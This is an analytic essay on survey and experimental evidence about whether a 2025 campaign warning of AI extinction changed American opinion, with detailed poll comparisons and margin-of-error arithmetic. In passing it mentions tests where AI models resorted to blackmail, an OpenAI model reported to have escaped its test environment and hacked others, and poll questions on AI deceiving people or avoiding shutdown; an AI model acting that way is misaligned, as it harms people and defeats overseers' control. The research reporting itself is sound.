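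The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most. On a scale from one to seven, it cut the share who chose the lowest rating to a third of the control group's and raised the share who chose the highest from 2% to 9%. It also produced the largest rise in support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles raised support for regulation by a federal agency. The hopeful one raised it slightly more than the others, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the frightening article less credible, which limited its effect. The hopeful article probably also made readers think regulation was more likely to work.

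Johanna warned that the project tested too many things without firm hypotheses and that the results should be read with caution. The project also used only one article for each tone, so there is no way to tell whether fear or some other feature of the text caused the effect. Still, the pattern fits MIRI's assumption that blunt warnings raise alarm, though the least hopeful message was also the least believable.

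In a more recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people think differently about AI when a text describes it in human terms, such as "thinking" or "deciding". They found little or no effect. To check that their method could detect a change, they gave one group a packet named "Doomsday", with excerpts from a white paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The other four groups read neutral explainers about language models or recommendation systems.

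Opinions of AI's effect on society worsened by 0.40 on a five-point scale among the 97 people in the Doomsday group and improved by 0.05 to 0.13 in the neutral groups. Confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 in the Doomsday group and rose by 0.13 to 0.27 in the others. The gap between the Doomsday group and the others was therefore about half a point on both questions, roughly twice the effect of the headlines, though the questions differ too much for a strict comparison.

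Hou and colleagues called their result inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to MIRI's argument. Before the reading, their surveys asked about milder possibilities, such as people relying too much on AI. Afterward, they asked about harsher ones, such as people being unable to turn it off. As one would expect, agreement fell in every group, but it fell by 0.14 among the Doomsday readers and by 0.29 to 0.75 among the rest. Hou and colleagues did not test that difference, but it may be a sign that the warnings raised fear of losing control and that a plain before-and-after comparison hid the effect.

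Many of the older surveys have no comparison group, which is a good reason to distrust them. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works to raise awareness of extinction risk, showed each of seven news articles or videos to 50 Americans and questioned them before and after. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* that spring, which called for shutting down advanced AI development, produced the largest rise in the average estimate of the danger, 11 points. Another *Time* article about uncontrollable AI produced a rise of about four. With 50 readers each, the gap could easily be luck, so it is weak evidence that Yudkowsky is unusually persuasive. A short Fox News clip of the White House responding to concerns about AI raised the average by about eight points, as much as an article in *The Economist* explaining how to stop AI going rogue, so part of the increase may come from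 asking people about extinction twice in a few minutes.

In a pilot study by Wilson, who favours spreading such messages widely, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. This sounds like a much larger effect than a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this study also lacked a comparison group that read about another subject, so it can't show how much of the change was due to the article.

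### People who already know the field

The flat result among Harvard's self-described experts resembles that of an experiment on professionals. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with postgraduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. Each read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

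Their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as those in the other studies. Some comments suggest real resistance, however. One reader objected that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, and that trends do not predict the future.

Field's experts probably differed from Harvard's. They were experts in building AI, while the ten at Harvard had said they were experts on the arguments about extinction. Nearly two-thirds of Field's sample had never come across the term "instrumental convergence" or knew it only by name. It refers to the idea that an AI would want things like self-preservation whatever its final goal, which is a central step in MIRI's argument. Their unfamiliarity with it weakens the explanation that the Harvard gradient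 came only from how new the argument was to people, because Field's experts should then have changed their opinions a good deal. Training in the field may give people other reasons to keep their opinions, or a few pages may be too little to overcome them.

### Persuasive and motivating are different things

One study from the middle of the campaign seems to contradict the others. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages about AI would most move them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs came first, and messages about children also did well. The three messages about extinction had the lowest average score of the six themes, though adults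 aged 18 to 24 ranked extinction fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues argued that the book's title was a mistake. They drew on psychological research which holds that people reminded of their own death become defensive and cling to what they already believe. On this view, people notice the phrase "everyone dies" and then dismiss the warning.

Trippenbach and colleagues' data do not test whether frightening messages provoke a defensive reaction. Respondents ranked 18 messages against each other, so one would have come last even if all 18 were persuasive. Nobody measured what respondents thought about extinction before or after. Where researchers did measure it, people who read a frightening text mostly became more worried, which is the opposite of what the defensive reaction predicts. Trippenbach's team also favours a strategy built around jobs and children, so they too had a preferred answer.

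Their result still matters for the campaign because MIRI also needed people to rank the issue highly. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are consistent with it, since their readers still rated present harms well above extinction even after reading five headlines about extinction.

Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest a compromise. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, reports that men and women on both the left and the right responded to a story that began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then reached future catastrophe. Focus groups show which lines people like, but they don't measure how many people would change their minds. MIRI's 2025 campaign had to ask people to imagine a rogue AI because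 the OpenAI incident had not happened yet, but by August 2026 speakers could cite it as an example.

### Whether the change lasts

All of these studies measured opinion within minutes of the message, or about an hour at most. The Existential Risk Observatory and Field both listed this as a limitation. Hou and colleagues added that an effect too small to detect in one sitting might build up if people saw the same language day after day.

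Research on political advertising gives some reason to doubt that such shifts last. When researchers question people again a week or more after they have seen an advertisement, they often find that much of the effect has gone. People forget the details, hear the other side, or return to what their friends think. The effect of reading five headlines about AI in a paid survey may well fade in the same way. If half of the Harvard shift were gone by April, about three points would remain.

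The main reason to expect a longer effect is that the book demands more of people than a headline does. A reader who spends eight hours with an argument, and perhaps discusses it with a friend, has more to remember. The rise in confidence at Harvard may be a sign of this, and Kestin and Soares take it as evidence that people had updated their beliefs. The evidence is weak, because a good speaker can leave an audience feeling sure of something for one evening. Johanna found that people who had read the frightening or the hopeful article were somewhat more likely to say they would look for more information and bring up the subject in the next six months. If they did, the first exposure would lead to others and its effect might not fade. The differences were small, though, and people often fail to do what they tell a survey they will.

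The Harvard survey collected no names, so its respondents cannot be traced. Prolific, however, lets researchers contact earlier participants, and Hoes and Gilardi kept track of theirs to exclude them from later studies. They could easily have used the same records to invite participants back after a month and ask the questions again.

### From one reader to a country

The argument therefore probably has a modest effect that varies from person to person. Someone who spends an hour on it for the first time might raise their estimate of the danger by about ten points that day. Someone who has followed the debate for years probably won't change theirs. Reading a few headlines affects most people slightly. Warnings that dwell on the danger alarm people more than hopeful ones do, but people find them somewhat less credible.

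Multiplying that by the size of the audience would probably overstate the campaign's effect on America, first because the people whose views move most are the least likely to turn up. At Harvard, only 16 of the 89 knew little or nothing about the subject beforehand, even though it was a general science lecture. Yudkowsky's own followers would have been closer to the bottom rows of the table. An experiment chooses who reads the message, so its result describes an average volunteer, including many who would never have clicked on it. The campaign's real audience was probably harder to persuade than those volunteers.

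Participants in experiments also read more closely than the public does. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50, gave a comprehension test after every article and discarded the answers of anyone who scored below seven out of nine. Outside a study, most people who come across an article on superintelligence read only the headline. They also hear rebuttals. A podcast listener who hears Soares may hear an AI executive call the idea science fiction a few days later, and the two effects may cancel out.

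Even if none of this mattered, about 41 million people would have to attend an event like the one at Harvard and keep the whole 6.4-point gain to raise the average estimate among American adults by one point. If they were all newcomers who moved 12 points, it would still take about 22 million.

Public opinion can also change without anyone reading an argument. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a steep recent rise in awareness, which its writer tentatively attributes to faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue systems. An experiment would miss such a change because the news reaches the control group too.

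## National polls that repeated the same question

A national poll that asks the same question on several dates can detect changes that the experiments missed, because each wave samples the whole country, including people who follow the news but would never open the book. Comparable opinion data on AI are rare, and most surveys cover only one point in time, according to Our World in Data, a research site that charts long-run trends. The most useful series for judging the campaign comes from the polling company YouGov, which has asked Americans about extinction from AI in almost identical words since 2023. Concern rose in the first half of 2025, before the book came out, and had barely changed nine months later.

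### Concern about the end of the human race

YouGov asks people how concerned they are, if at all, about the possibility that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, by far the largest sample in the series, and YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs, a trade site for marketers, reported the result from late 2024. The later figures come from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a March 2025 survey; a YouGov (2025) article on a June 2025 survey; and YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey from spring 2026.

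| Dates | People surveyed | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | | | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then rose by nine, so whether the polls show an increase depends on the starting date. The April 2023 figure may be a peak rather than a normal level, because Yudkowsky's article in *Time* and a great deal of other alarmed coverage appeared that spring.

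The June 2025 poll closed eleven weeks before the book was released. Concern had already risen by six points since March, or about 16 million adults. MIRI had announced the book in mid-May, but in the six weeks before the poll closed, its campaign consisted mostly of appeals for pre-orders and a few interviews. If the third-hand figure of 5,000 pre-orders is roughly right, it seems unlikely that so small an effort moved 16 million people. From June to the following April, which included the release, nearly all the big interviews and the rest of the campaign, concern rose by two points.

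YouGov seems to have published no result for this question between July 2025 and the end of March 2026. It ran a survey about AI in January 2026, but the seven questions it released did not include the one on extinction. If concern jumped in October, when the book was in the news, and faded over the winter, the table would not show it.

The question's wording barely changed, but its place in the survey and the questions before it also changed. In April 2023 it was the third of three questions. In March 2025 it was the tenth, and people answered it after rating their concern about 15 other harms, from deepfakes to harmful weapons. In April 2026 it was the thirtieth. Immediately before it, YouGov asked who should be legally responsible when a chatbot encourages people to harm themselves, and whether people would rather trust generals or AI systems with decisions about deadly force. Thinking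 about AI making those decisions may make people more likely to say they worry about human extinction. Nobody has measured the effect, but it probably raised the latest figure, which makes the two-point rise even weaker evidence of a change in opinion.

### The smallest change a poll can detect

The difference between two polls contains error from both, but its margin of error is smaller than the sum of their margins because the errors often partly cancel. The usual method is to square each margin, add the squares and take the square root. For two polls with margins of 3.8 points each, that gives √(3.8² + 3.8²), or about 5.4 points. A difference smaller than that could easily be due to chance.

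YouGov reported a margin of error of 3.8 points for its April 2026 survey of 1,099 people, while the textbook margin for a sample that size is about 3.0. The reported margin is larger because YouGov gave some people's answers a weight of about 5 and others a weight of about 0.05, and unequal weights make estimates less precise. Statisticians often estimate this loss of precision as one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation, which here is 1 + 0.809², or 1.65. Dividing 1,099 by 1.65 gives an effective sample of about 665 people, for which the textbook margin is 3.8 points.

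Weighting also adds uncertainty to polls that recruit people at random. For *AI Topline* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 people from a randomly recruited panel, and weighting increased the variance by a nearly identical factor of 1.68. The margin of error was 3.5 points, compared with 2.7 for an unweighted simple random sample of that size.

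In a country of roughly 260 million adults, the 5.4-point change needed for detection is about 14 million people, three million more than a pair of unweighted 1,000-person polls would need. This is a net figure, so anyone who became less worried would cancel out someone who became more worried. A campaign could change the minds of five million Americans, a large achievement for a group with seven communications staff, without producing a detectable change in this series.

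Confirming a one-point shift would take far larger polls. The margin of error on the difference would have to shrink from 5.4 points to 1, and because margins shrink only with the square root of the sample size, each wave would need about 29 times as many people, or roughly 32,000. Polls of that size would still miss a true one-point shift about half the time, because sampling error would make the measured shift slightly smaller than one point. A four-in-five chance of detecting it would require about 65,000 people per wave.

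One very large poll does not make a comparison much more precise if the other poll is small. The April 2023 poll of 20,810 people probably had a margin of error of just under one point. But the difference between that poll and one of 1,100 people has a margin of about 3.9 points, nearly all of it from the smaller sample.

The seven-point fall in the table between November 2023 and late 2024 is larger than chance would usually produce. The six-point rise from March to June 2025 barely exceeds the margin of error on the difference between those two polls, about 5.7 points, and rounding could put it on either side. The two-point rise from June 2025 to April 2026 is well within its margin of about 5.5 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise of about 7.5. The series therefore rules out a very large national shift after the book's release, but it is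 too imprecise to distinguish a five-point rise, which MIRI would have welcomed, from no change.

### Answers that rose together and then levelled off

YouGov also asks whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative. The share expecting negative effects rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. The only two readings from after the book's release are 49% in January 2026, from YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), and 46% that April, which average half a point above the June figure. The 13-point rise in half a year is much too large to be chance, and it had ended, or at least paused, before the book came out.

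The June article also listed four particular worries that had grown since March. YouGov asked about all four again in April 2026, so six questions have readings on the same three dates:

| Share of adults | March 2025 | June 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% | 43% | 45% |
| Expect negative effects on society | 40% | 47% | 46% |
| Very concerned about deepfakes | 58% | 63% | 63% |
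| Very concerned about dependence on technology | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| Very concerned about loss of human creativity and drive | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Very concerned about less face-to-face contact | 41% | 46% | 47% |

All six rose by five to seven points in less than four months, then moved by two points at most over the next nine. The same people answered all the June questions, so the six rises are not independent evidence, and one unusually gloomy sample would have produced them all. But if that had happened, a new sample in April 2026 should have drifted back towards the March figures, and it did not. YouGov also chose the last four worries for its article because they had grown, which exaggerates the jump but makes the lack of a later fall more striking. Another answer, distrust of AI's accuracy, rose from 43% in March to 50% in June but fell back to 45% the following April.

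The simplest reading is that Americans became more uneasy about AI in general in the spring of 2025 and stayed that way. Concern about extinction rose along with concern about deepfakes and a decline in human contact, which the book is not about. If MIRI's message had caused a separate rise in fear of extinction that autumn, concern about extinction should have risen noticeably more than the other concerns by April 2026. It rose two points while the others rose one or none, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

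Young adults account for much of the national rise. In March 2025, 26% of adults under 30 expected AI's effects on society to be negative. That figure was 56% in January 2026 and 44% in April. Among those aged 65 or over, it fell from 54% to 50% and then 44%, while it barely moved among people aged 45 to 64. Each age group had only 200 to 400 people in it, so a change among the under-30s between two waves has to exceed roughly eleven points to mean much. Their rise was well above that. Young adults are likely to watch long interviews on YouTube, so the campaign might have reached more of them than of older people. But they also use AI tools most and have the most working life ahead of them, which could explain the rise too. The June 2025 article gave no figures by age, so it is unclear how much of their change came before the book.

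### Questions closer to the book's argument

Negative feelings about AI don't imply agreement with MIRI's claim, which depends on the book's first premise, that AI will become far more capable than people. YouGov found less support for this premise after the campaign than before it. In March 2025, 60% of adults thought AI already was more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. In April 2026, 54% did. That six-point drop is borderline, but the share giving one of the two strongest answers, "it already is" or "very likely", fell from 38% to 30%, which chance would rarely produce. The fall is odd because AI progressed rapidly in those months. Perhaps more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes.

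A poll from the middle of the campaign shows how loosely people hold these beliefs. Android Central reported on a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo, conducted from 23 to 27 October 2025, five weeks after the book's release. According to the article's headline, most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. But 61% also thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving and yet "never surpass human intelligence". Both answers could be true, since an AI less intelligent than humans could still launch missiles, but few people who gave both can have had Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in mind. The question seems to have been asked only once, so it cannot show whether the book changed anyone's views.

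The item in YouGov's list of worries that comes nearest to loss of control is "a decline of human oversight in decision-making". The share of people very concerned about it rose from 47% in March 2025 to 57% in April 2026. Each person in the later survey saw only ten of the 15 worries, so about 730 people rated this one. A change would need to exceed six points to stand out from noise, and this one did. The share who were at least somewhat concerned hardly moved, from 79% to 80%, so the change was in how strongly people were concerned. But concern that AI would worsen mental health problems also rose ten points, and MIRI had nothing to do with that. Many people would also probably take "human oversight" to mean something like a person checking a bank's automated loan decisions.

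YouGov also asks people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. In August 2025, 16% of respondents to a second survey, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), picked "robots / artificial intelligence". It ranked fifth, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%), and one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis. YouGov's write-up of its 2023 polling also reported at least four possible causes of extinction that worried more Americans than AI did.

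This question would suit MIRI better than the one about concern, because respondents have to weigh AI against other dangers, which partly screens out people who are simply anxious about everything. YouGov labels it a "tracking" question, meaning one that it repeats, but does not appear to have published a later wave. August is late for a baseline, but most of the interviews and reviews came later. If the next wave put AI at, say, 25%, the rise would be much larger than chance would explain.

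### Jobs and daily life

The largest change in any series that spans the campaign comes from Quinnipiac University's polls, which ask whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% of Americans expected more harm, and in March 2026, 55% did. The April poll is a good baseline because it took place the month before MIRI announced the book. The 11-point rise represents about 29 million adults and is roughly twice the smallest change that two ordinary polls can detect.

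But Quinnipiac's question is about daily life, and YouGov found no change on a similar question at nearly the same dates. When YouGov asked whether AI's effects on "your own life" would be positive or negative, 28% expected negative effects in both March 2025 and April 2026. The results probably differ because YouGov lets people choose "neither positive nor negative", as nearly a third did in each wave. Quinnipiac's wording sets harm against good, which pushes people with mild doubts to pick a side. A slight worsening of mood could then move millions of people from one answer to the other.

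The two questions about personal effects also cover everything from a chatbot's bad medical advice to a child cheating on homework. Someone who has never heard of superintelligence could answer "more harm" and might be content with better rules for schools. MIRI needs people, including those who find today's chatbots useful, to think that nobody should build a particular kind of AI.

The share of American workers concerned that they might lose their job, hours or pay because of AI has been steady. It was 34% or 35% in four YouGov polls between July 2023 and June 2025, and 36% in April 2026. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry varied more, from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025 and 41% in April 2026. CBS News (2026) found that a majority of 2,064 adults surveyed in May 2026 expected AI to take away American jobs, as a majority had over the past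 year.

The figures for jobs make it less likely that fear for people's livelihoods drove the 2025 rise in concern about extinction. If it had, workers should have become more worried about their own jobs that spring, or at least more pessimistic about their industries. Instead, they became less pessimistic while more Americans began to worry about human extinction.

The Pew Research Center has a longer series on whether the growing use of AI in daily life leaves people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stood at 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025. Pew's series therefore shows the 2023 rise, as YouGov's might if it went back further, but nothing like the fall and recovery that followed. The June 2025 figure can serve only as a baseline for the book. Because so many people were already concerned, a question this general may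 also have little room to show new worries. Someone who was concerned about deepfakes in 2023 and is concerned about extinction now would give the same answer both times.

Other organisations repeat their questions, but at the wrong times or on other subjects. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) compares a survey from February and March 2026 with one from June and July, both after the campaign. The National AI Opinion Monitor, described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), has run three waves since October 2024, spanning the book's release. It surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026, and two waves of that size could probably detect a change of about 2.5 points, less than half the shift that YouGov's polls would need. But the project focuses on how people use AI, what they know about it and how much they trust it. Repeating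 one question about extinction in a survey like that would have been more useful than most of the polls described here.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Headlines became much more dramatic in September 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a Politico poll which found that most Americans believed AI could destroy humanity. Two other articles seem to cover the same poll. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) gave the figure as 63%, and *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two weeks later, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

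Fear of extinction may have soared over the summer, but comparing 63% or 73% with YouGov's 45% from April can't establish that, because neither of the later questions appears to have been asked before in the same words. Wording alone can produce gaps of this size. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that when The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters around the start of June 2026, 27% said it was likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. That was 18 points below the share who had told YouGov two months earlier that they were concerned about it. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, such as a house fire. YouGov's question also doesn't specify whether to consider the odds of extinction or only the outcome, which most people would call concerning.

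Another YouGov survey shows that a difference of a few points is weak evidence of a change in opinion. When YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, 41% were concerned, four points lower than the April 2026 result for AI. Since AI is a technology, the figure for "a technology" should be at least as high as the figure for AI. Sampling error could explain the gap, or people may think of phones rather than AI when they hear the word "technology".

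Jain's poll also found that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did. Those voters are the most likely to call a senator's office, but if the campaign had doubled their number, an ordinary national poll could not have detected the two-point change.

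Some of the autumn results come from repeated questions. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a similar rise in Britain after a week of public warnings. On 5 November, YouGov again asked Americans about AI's effects on society, in *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026). All of these polls came at least eight months after the campaign, and after the summer's news about AI agents escaping from OpenAI, so a rise between spring and autumn would be very weak evidence of the book's effect. A September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found Americans worried about jobs,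 hopeful about scientific advances, and keener to slow AI development than to stop it.

The only autumn figure in the extinction series is broken down by political ideology. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with the late summer of 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The campaign had courted both sides, with Soares on Steve Bannon's show and Yudkowsky on Ezra Klein's, and nothing about the book suggested that concern would rise only among liberals.

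The divide seems to have opened late. On the society question, Democrats were two points more negative than Republicans in March 2025 and three points more negative in January 2026, both well within the noise. By April 2026 the gap was ten points, with 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans expecting AI's effects to be negative. Groups of 300 or 400 people are too small to date the change exactly. But overall concern about extinction was still no higher in April 2026 than three years before, so much of the liberals' 19-point rise may have come that summer, when the book had been out for most of a year.

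## Polls on banning or pausing superintelligence

Someone can want a ban without expecting AI to kill everyone, so support for a ban or a pause could have changed even if fear of extinction didn't. In 2023, two years before the book came out, 63% of Americans with an opinion already favoured banning AI smarter than humans. Later polls found roughly the same level of support for a ban or a pause. Nobody seems to have published results from an identically worded ban question asked both before and after the book's release. The campaign therefore didn't create the majority, but the polls can't show whether it added support.

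### Support in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. YouGov asked about the idea on 3 April, in the first poll of its series on the end of the human race. Across three versions of the question, 58% to 61% of people supported a pause and 19% to 23% opposed it. In one version, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. In another, it included the critics' reply that AI research could bring enormous social and economic benefits, and 60% still supported a pause.

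Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a similar question to 2,444 American adults later that month. To reduce pressure to agree, its researchers wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and briefly stated what other technology leaders thought. Of those polled, 51% were in support, 25% were opposed, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the lower support.

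The sample may explain the gap between the Rethink Priorities and YouGov results just as well. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, the site that Hoes and Gilardi used for their headline experiments. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares answers to the same survey from 1,510 people on Prolific and 1,099 people from Ipsos and other commercial panels, weighted to match the census. The Prolific group saw less risk in AI, and 57% of them wanted to ban sentient AI, compared with 66% of the other group. Factors such as age, income and politics explained little of the difference between the groups, so ordinary weighting would probably not have removed it. The nine-point difference on a ban is about the size of the gap between Rethink Priorities and YouGov.

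The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people regard animals and artificial minds, asked the earliest question about an outright ban. Between May and July 2023, it added a one-time supplement on safety to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes the supplement, in which 1,099 adults rated how far they agreed with statements including "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans." The survey did not define artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

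The Sentience Institute reported that 63% agreed with that ban, 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems, and 71% supported public campaigns to slow AI down. Pauketat and her co-authors took some of their risk and safety statements partly from Yudkowsky's writing that year, so they were testing something close to MIRI's position well before MIRI's book came out.

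The 63% leaves out everyone who chose "no opinion". If a tenth of the sample chose that, the share of all adults who favoured a ban would be about 57%. The agree-or-disagree format probably inflated the figure too, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. In the same survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. Those shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% of people would apparently have agreed with either version. Splitting them evenly between the two sides would put support for regulation at about 67%. The survey had no reversed version of the ban statement, so the same correction isn't possible for the 63%.

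The supplement also repeated YouGov's pause question, and 69% supported a pause, at least eight points more than YouGov had found a few months earlier. On YouGov's question about the end of the human race, 52% were concerned, compared with 46% in YouGov's poll. The news may have become more alarming between April and July, or the long run of statements about AI risk may have made people more cautious. The panels also differed. Polls with identical wording are comparable only if the pollster, the source of the sample and the surrounding questions also match. Otherwise, results can differ by eight points for reasons unrelated to a campaign.

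Rethink Priorities and the Sentience Institute interpreted the 2023 figures differently. Rethink Priorities found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, and concluded that more extreme stances might have little mass appeal, though communication could shift opinion. It also warned that some answers on such an unfamiliar subject might be "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot when a pollster asks. The Sentience Institute thought AI safety advocates could expect some success with strong proposals. Both may be right, since a large majority can support a ban in a poll even if few of them have thought about it before.

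### The AIMS waves

In the main AIMS survey, the institute repeatedly asks about banning the development of sentient AI, defined as AI that can have positive and negative experiences such as happiness and suffering. Support for a ban was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in November and December 2024. Each four-point rise is about as large as chance alone could produce between samples of this size, but the eight-point rise over the whole period is probably real.

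Support for banning sentient AI is a poor measure of support for banning superintelligence. MIRI's argument doesn't depend on whether an AI feels anything, and people may object to sentient machines for religious reasons or because they don't want to be responsible for a machine's suffering. In the 2023 supplement, 70% backed a ban on sentient AI, while 63% backed a ban on AI smarter than humans.

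The supplement's 70% is also eight points higher than the 62% in the main survey, which asked much the same question that year. The main survey framed its questions around morality, while the supplement framed them around risk and safety. Either the framing or the sample caused the gap.

The series still helps estimate what would have happened without the campaign. Support for banning sentient AI rose by an average of two or three points a year before MIRI announced its book. If that trend had continued, support would have reached about 69% by the end of 2025. Allowing for sampling error, only a result above roughly 73% would show that something unusual had happened that year.

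Pauketat (2026) writes in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the institute "ran another wave of AIMS in 2025 along with a supplement", but she gives neither results nor fieldwork dates. If the institute asked its questions in November and December, as it did in 2024, the 2024 and 2025 waves would fall on either side of the release, with the 2024 wave taken before MIRI had announced anything. If it asked them in the summer, the 2025 wave would be a second baseline.

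The new supplement could matter more if it repeated the statement about banning AI smarter than humans. As long as the fieldwork came after September, that would be the only ban question on superintelligence asked in the same words before and after the book. However, the comparison would start in mid-2023, so any change could reflect two years of new models and news as well as the campaign. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis published their write-up of the 2024 wave about 14 months after the fieldwork ended. At that pace, the 2025 figures would appear in early 2027.

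### The Future of Life Institute's poll

The poll closest to the book's release began 13 days after the book went on sale. The polling firm Bryson Gillette ran it, and the Future of Life Institute, which presumably paid for it, published it in October 2025, the same month as the institute's statement calling for a prohibition. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) covers 2,000 American adults who were reached by text message or through a panel and answered online between 29 September and 5 October.

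Sixty-four percent of respondents thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable. About 30% said never, and the other 34% would accept it once it was proven safe. Another 16% favoured going ahead under current conditions, and 16% fell somewhere in between. For expert-level AI, which matches skilled professionals but doesn't surpass them, 17% said never and 40% said not until it is safe.

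The views of both groups within the 64% are compatible with MIRI's proposed ban, which is also conditional. But a respondent who says "until proven safe" may expect that proof within three years rather than after generations of research.

Respondents read a good deal of background before answering. The survey described superhuman AI as far exceeding the best human performance in virtually all mental tasks, and gave examples that included improving itself and outmanoeuvring human organisations. It named Meta and OpenAI as companies that intend to build it. Respondents also read that many researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. A closing passage described the controversy between proponents, who expect enormous benefits, and critics, who warn of extreme risks.

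People also rated 25 reasons for and against development across the two kinds of AI. The reasons for superhuman AI included ending disease, ageing and death. The reasons against included the potential extinction of humanity, which 66% called a good reason not to build it. If the questionnaire followed the order of the report, people chose their overall position only after rating these reasons. One reasonable defence of this order is that an informed answer is worth more than a guess about an undefined term. But the 64% would then describe people who had just considered arguments about extinction, unlike most Americans.

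The descriptions may not have changed the result much, since the AIMS supplement got 63% without defining artificial general intelligence. The two polls agree partly by chance, because Bryson Gillette counted people who were unsure and AIMS excluded them. Excluding them would raise the Bryson Gillette figure to about 67%. The Bryson Gillette answer was also easier to accept because it included a conditional ban.

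The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), also reports that 64% of adults supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. People rated each approach separately, so they could support both, and at least 37% must have done so even though the two policies are incompatible. The 64% who supported a pause therefore include many who would have accepted a milder policy.

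Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what today's AI can do. Among the high scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI stopped or held back until safe, compared with 49% of the low scorers. The gap is only partly encouraging for a campaign that wanted to inform people, because some questions asked whether AI can already deceive people or act to avoid being shut down. People who worry about AI often cite these examples, so the test partly measured who had been listening to them. The high scorers were also older and better educated. But respondents who described themselves as having advanced or expert knowledge of AI leaned towards letting companies carry on.

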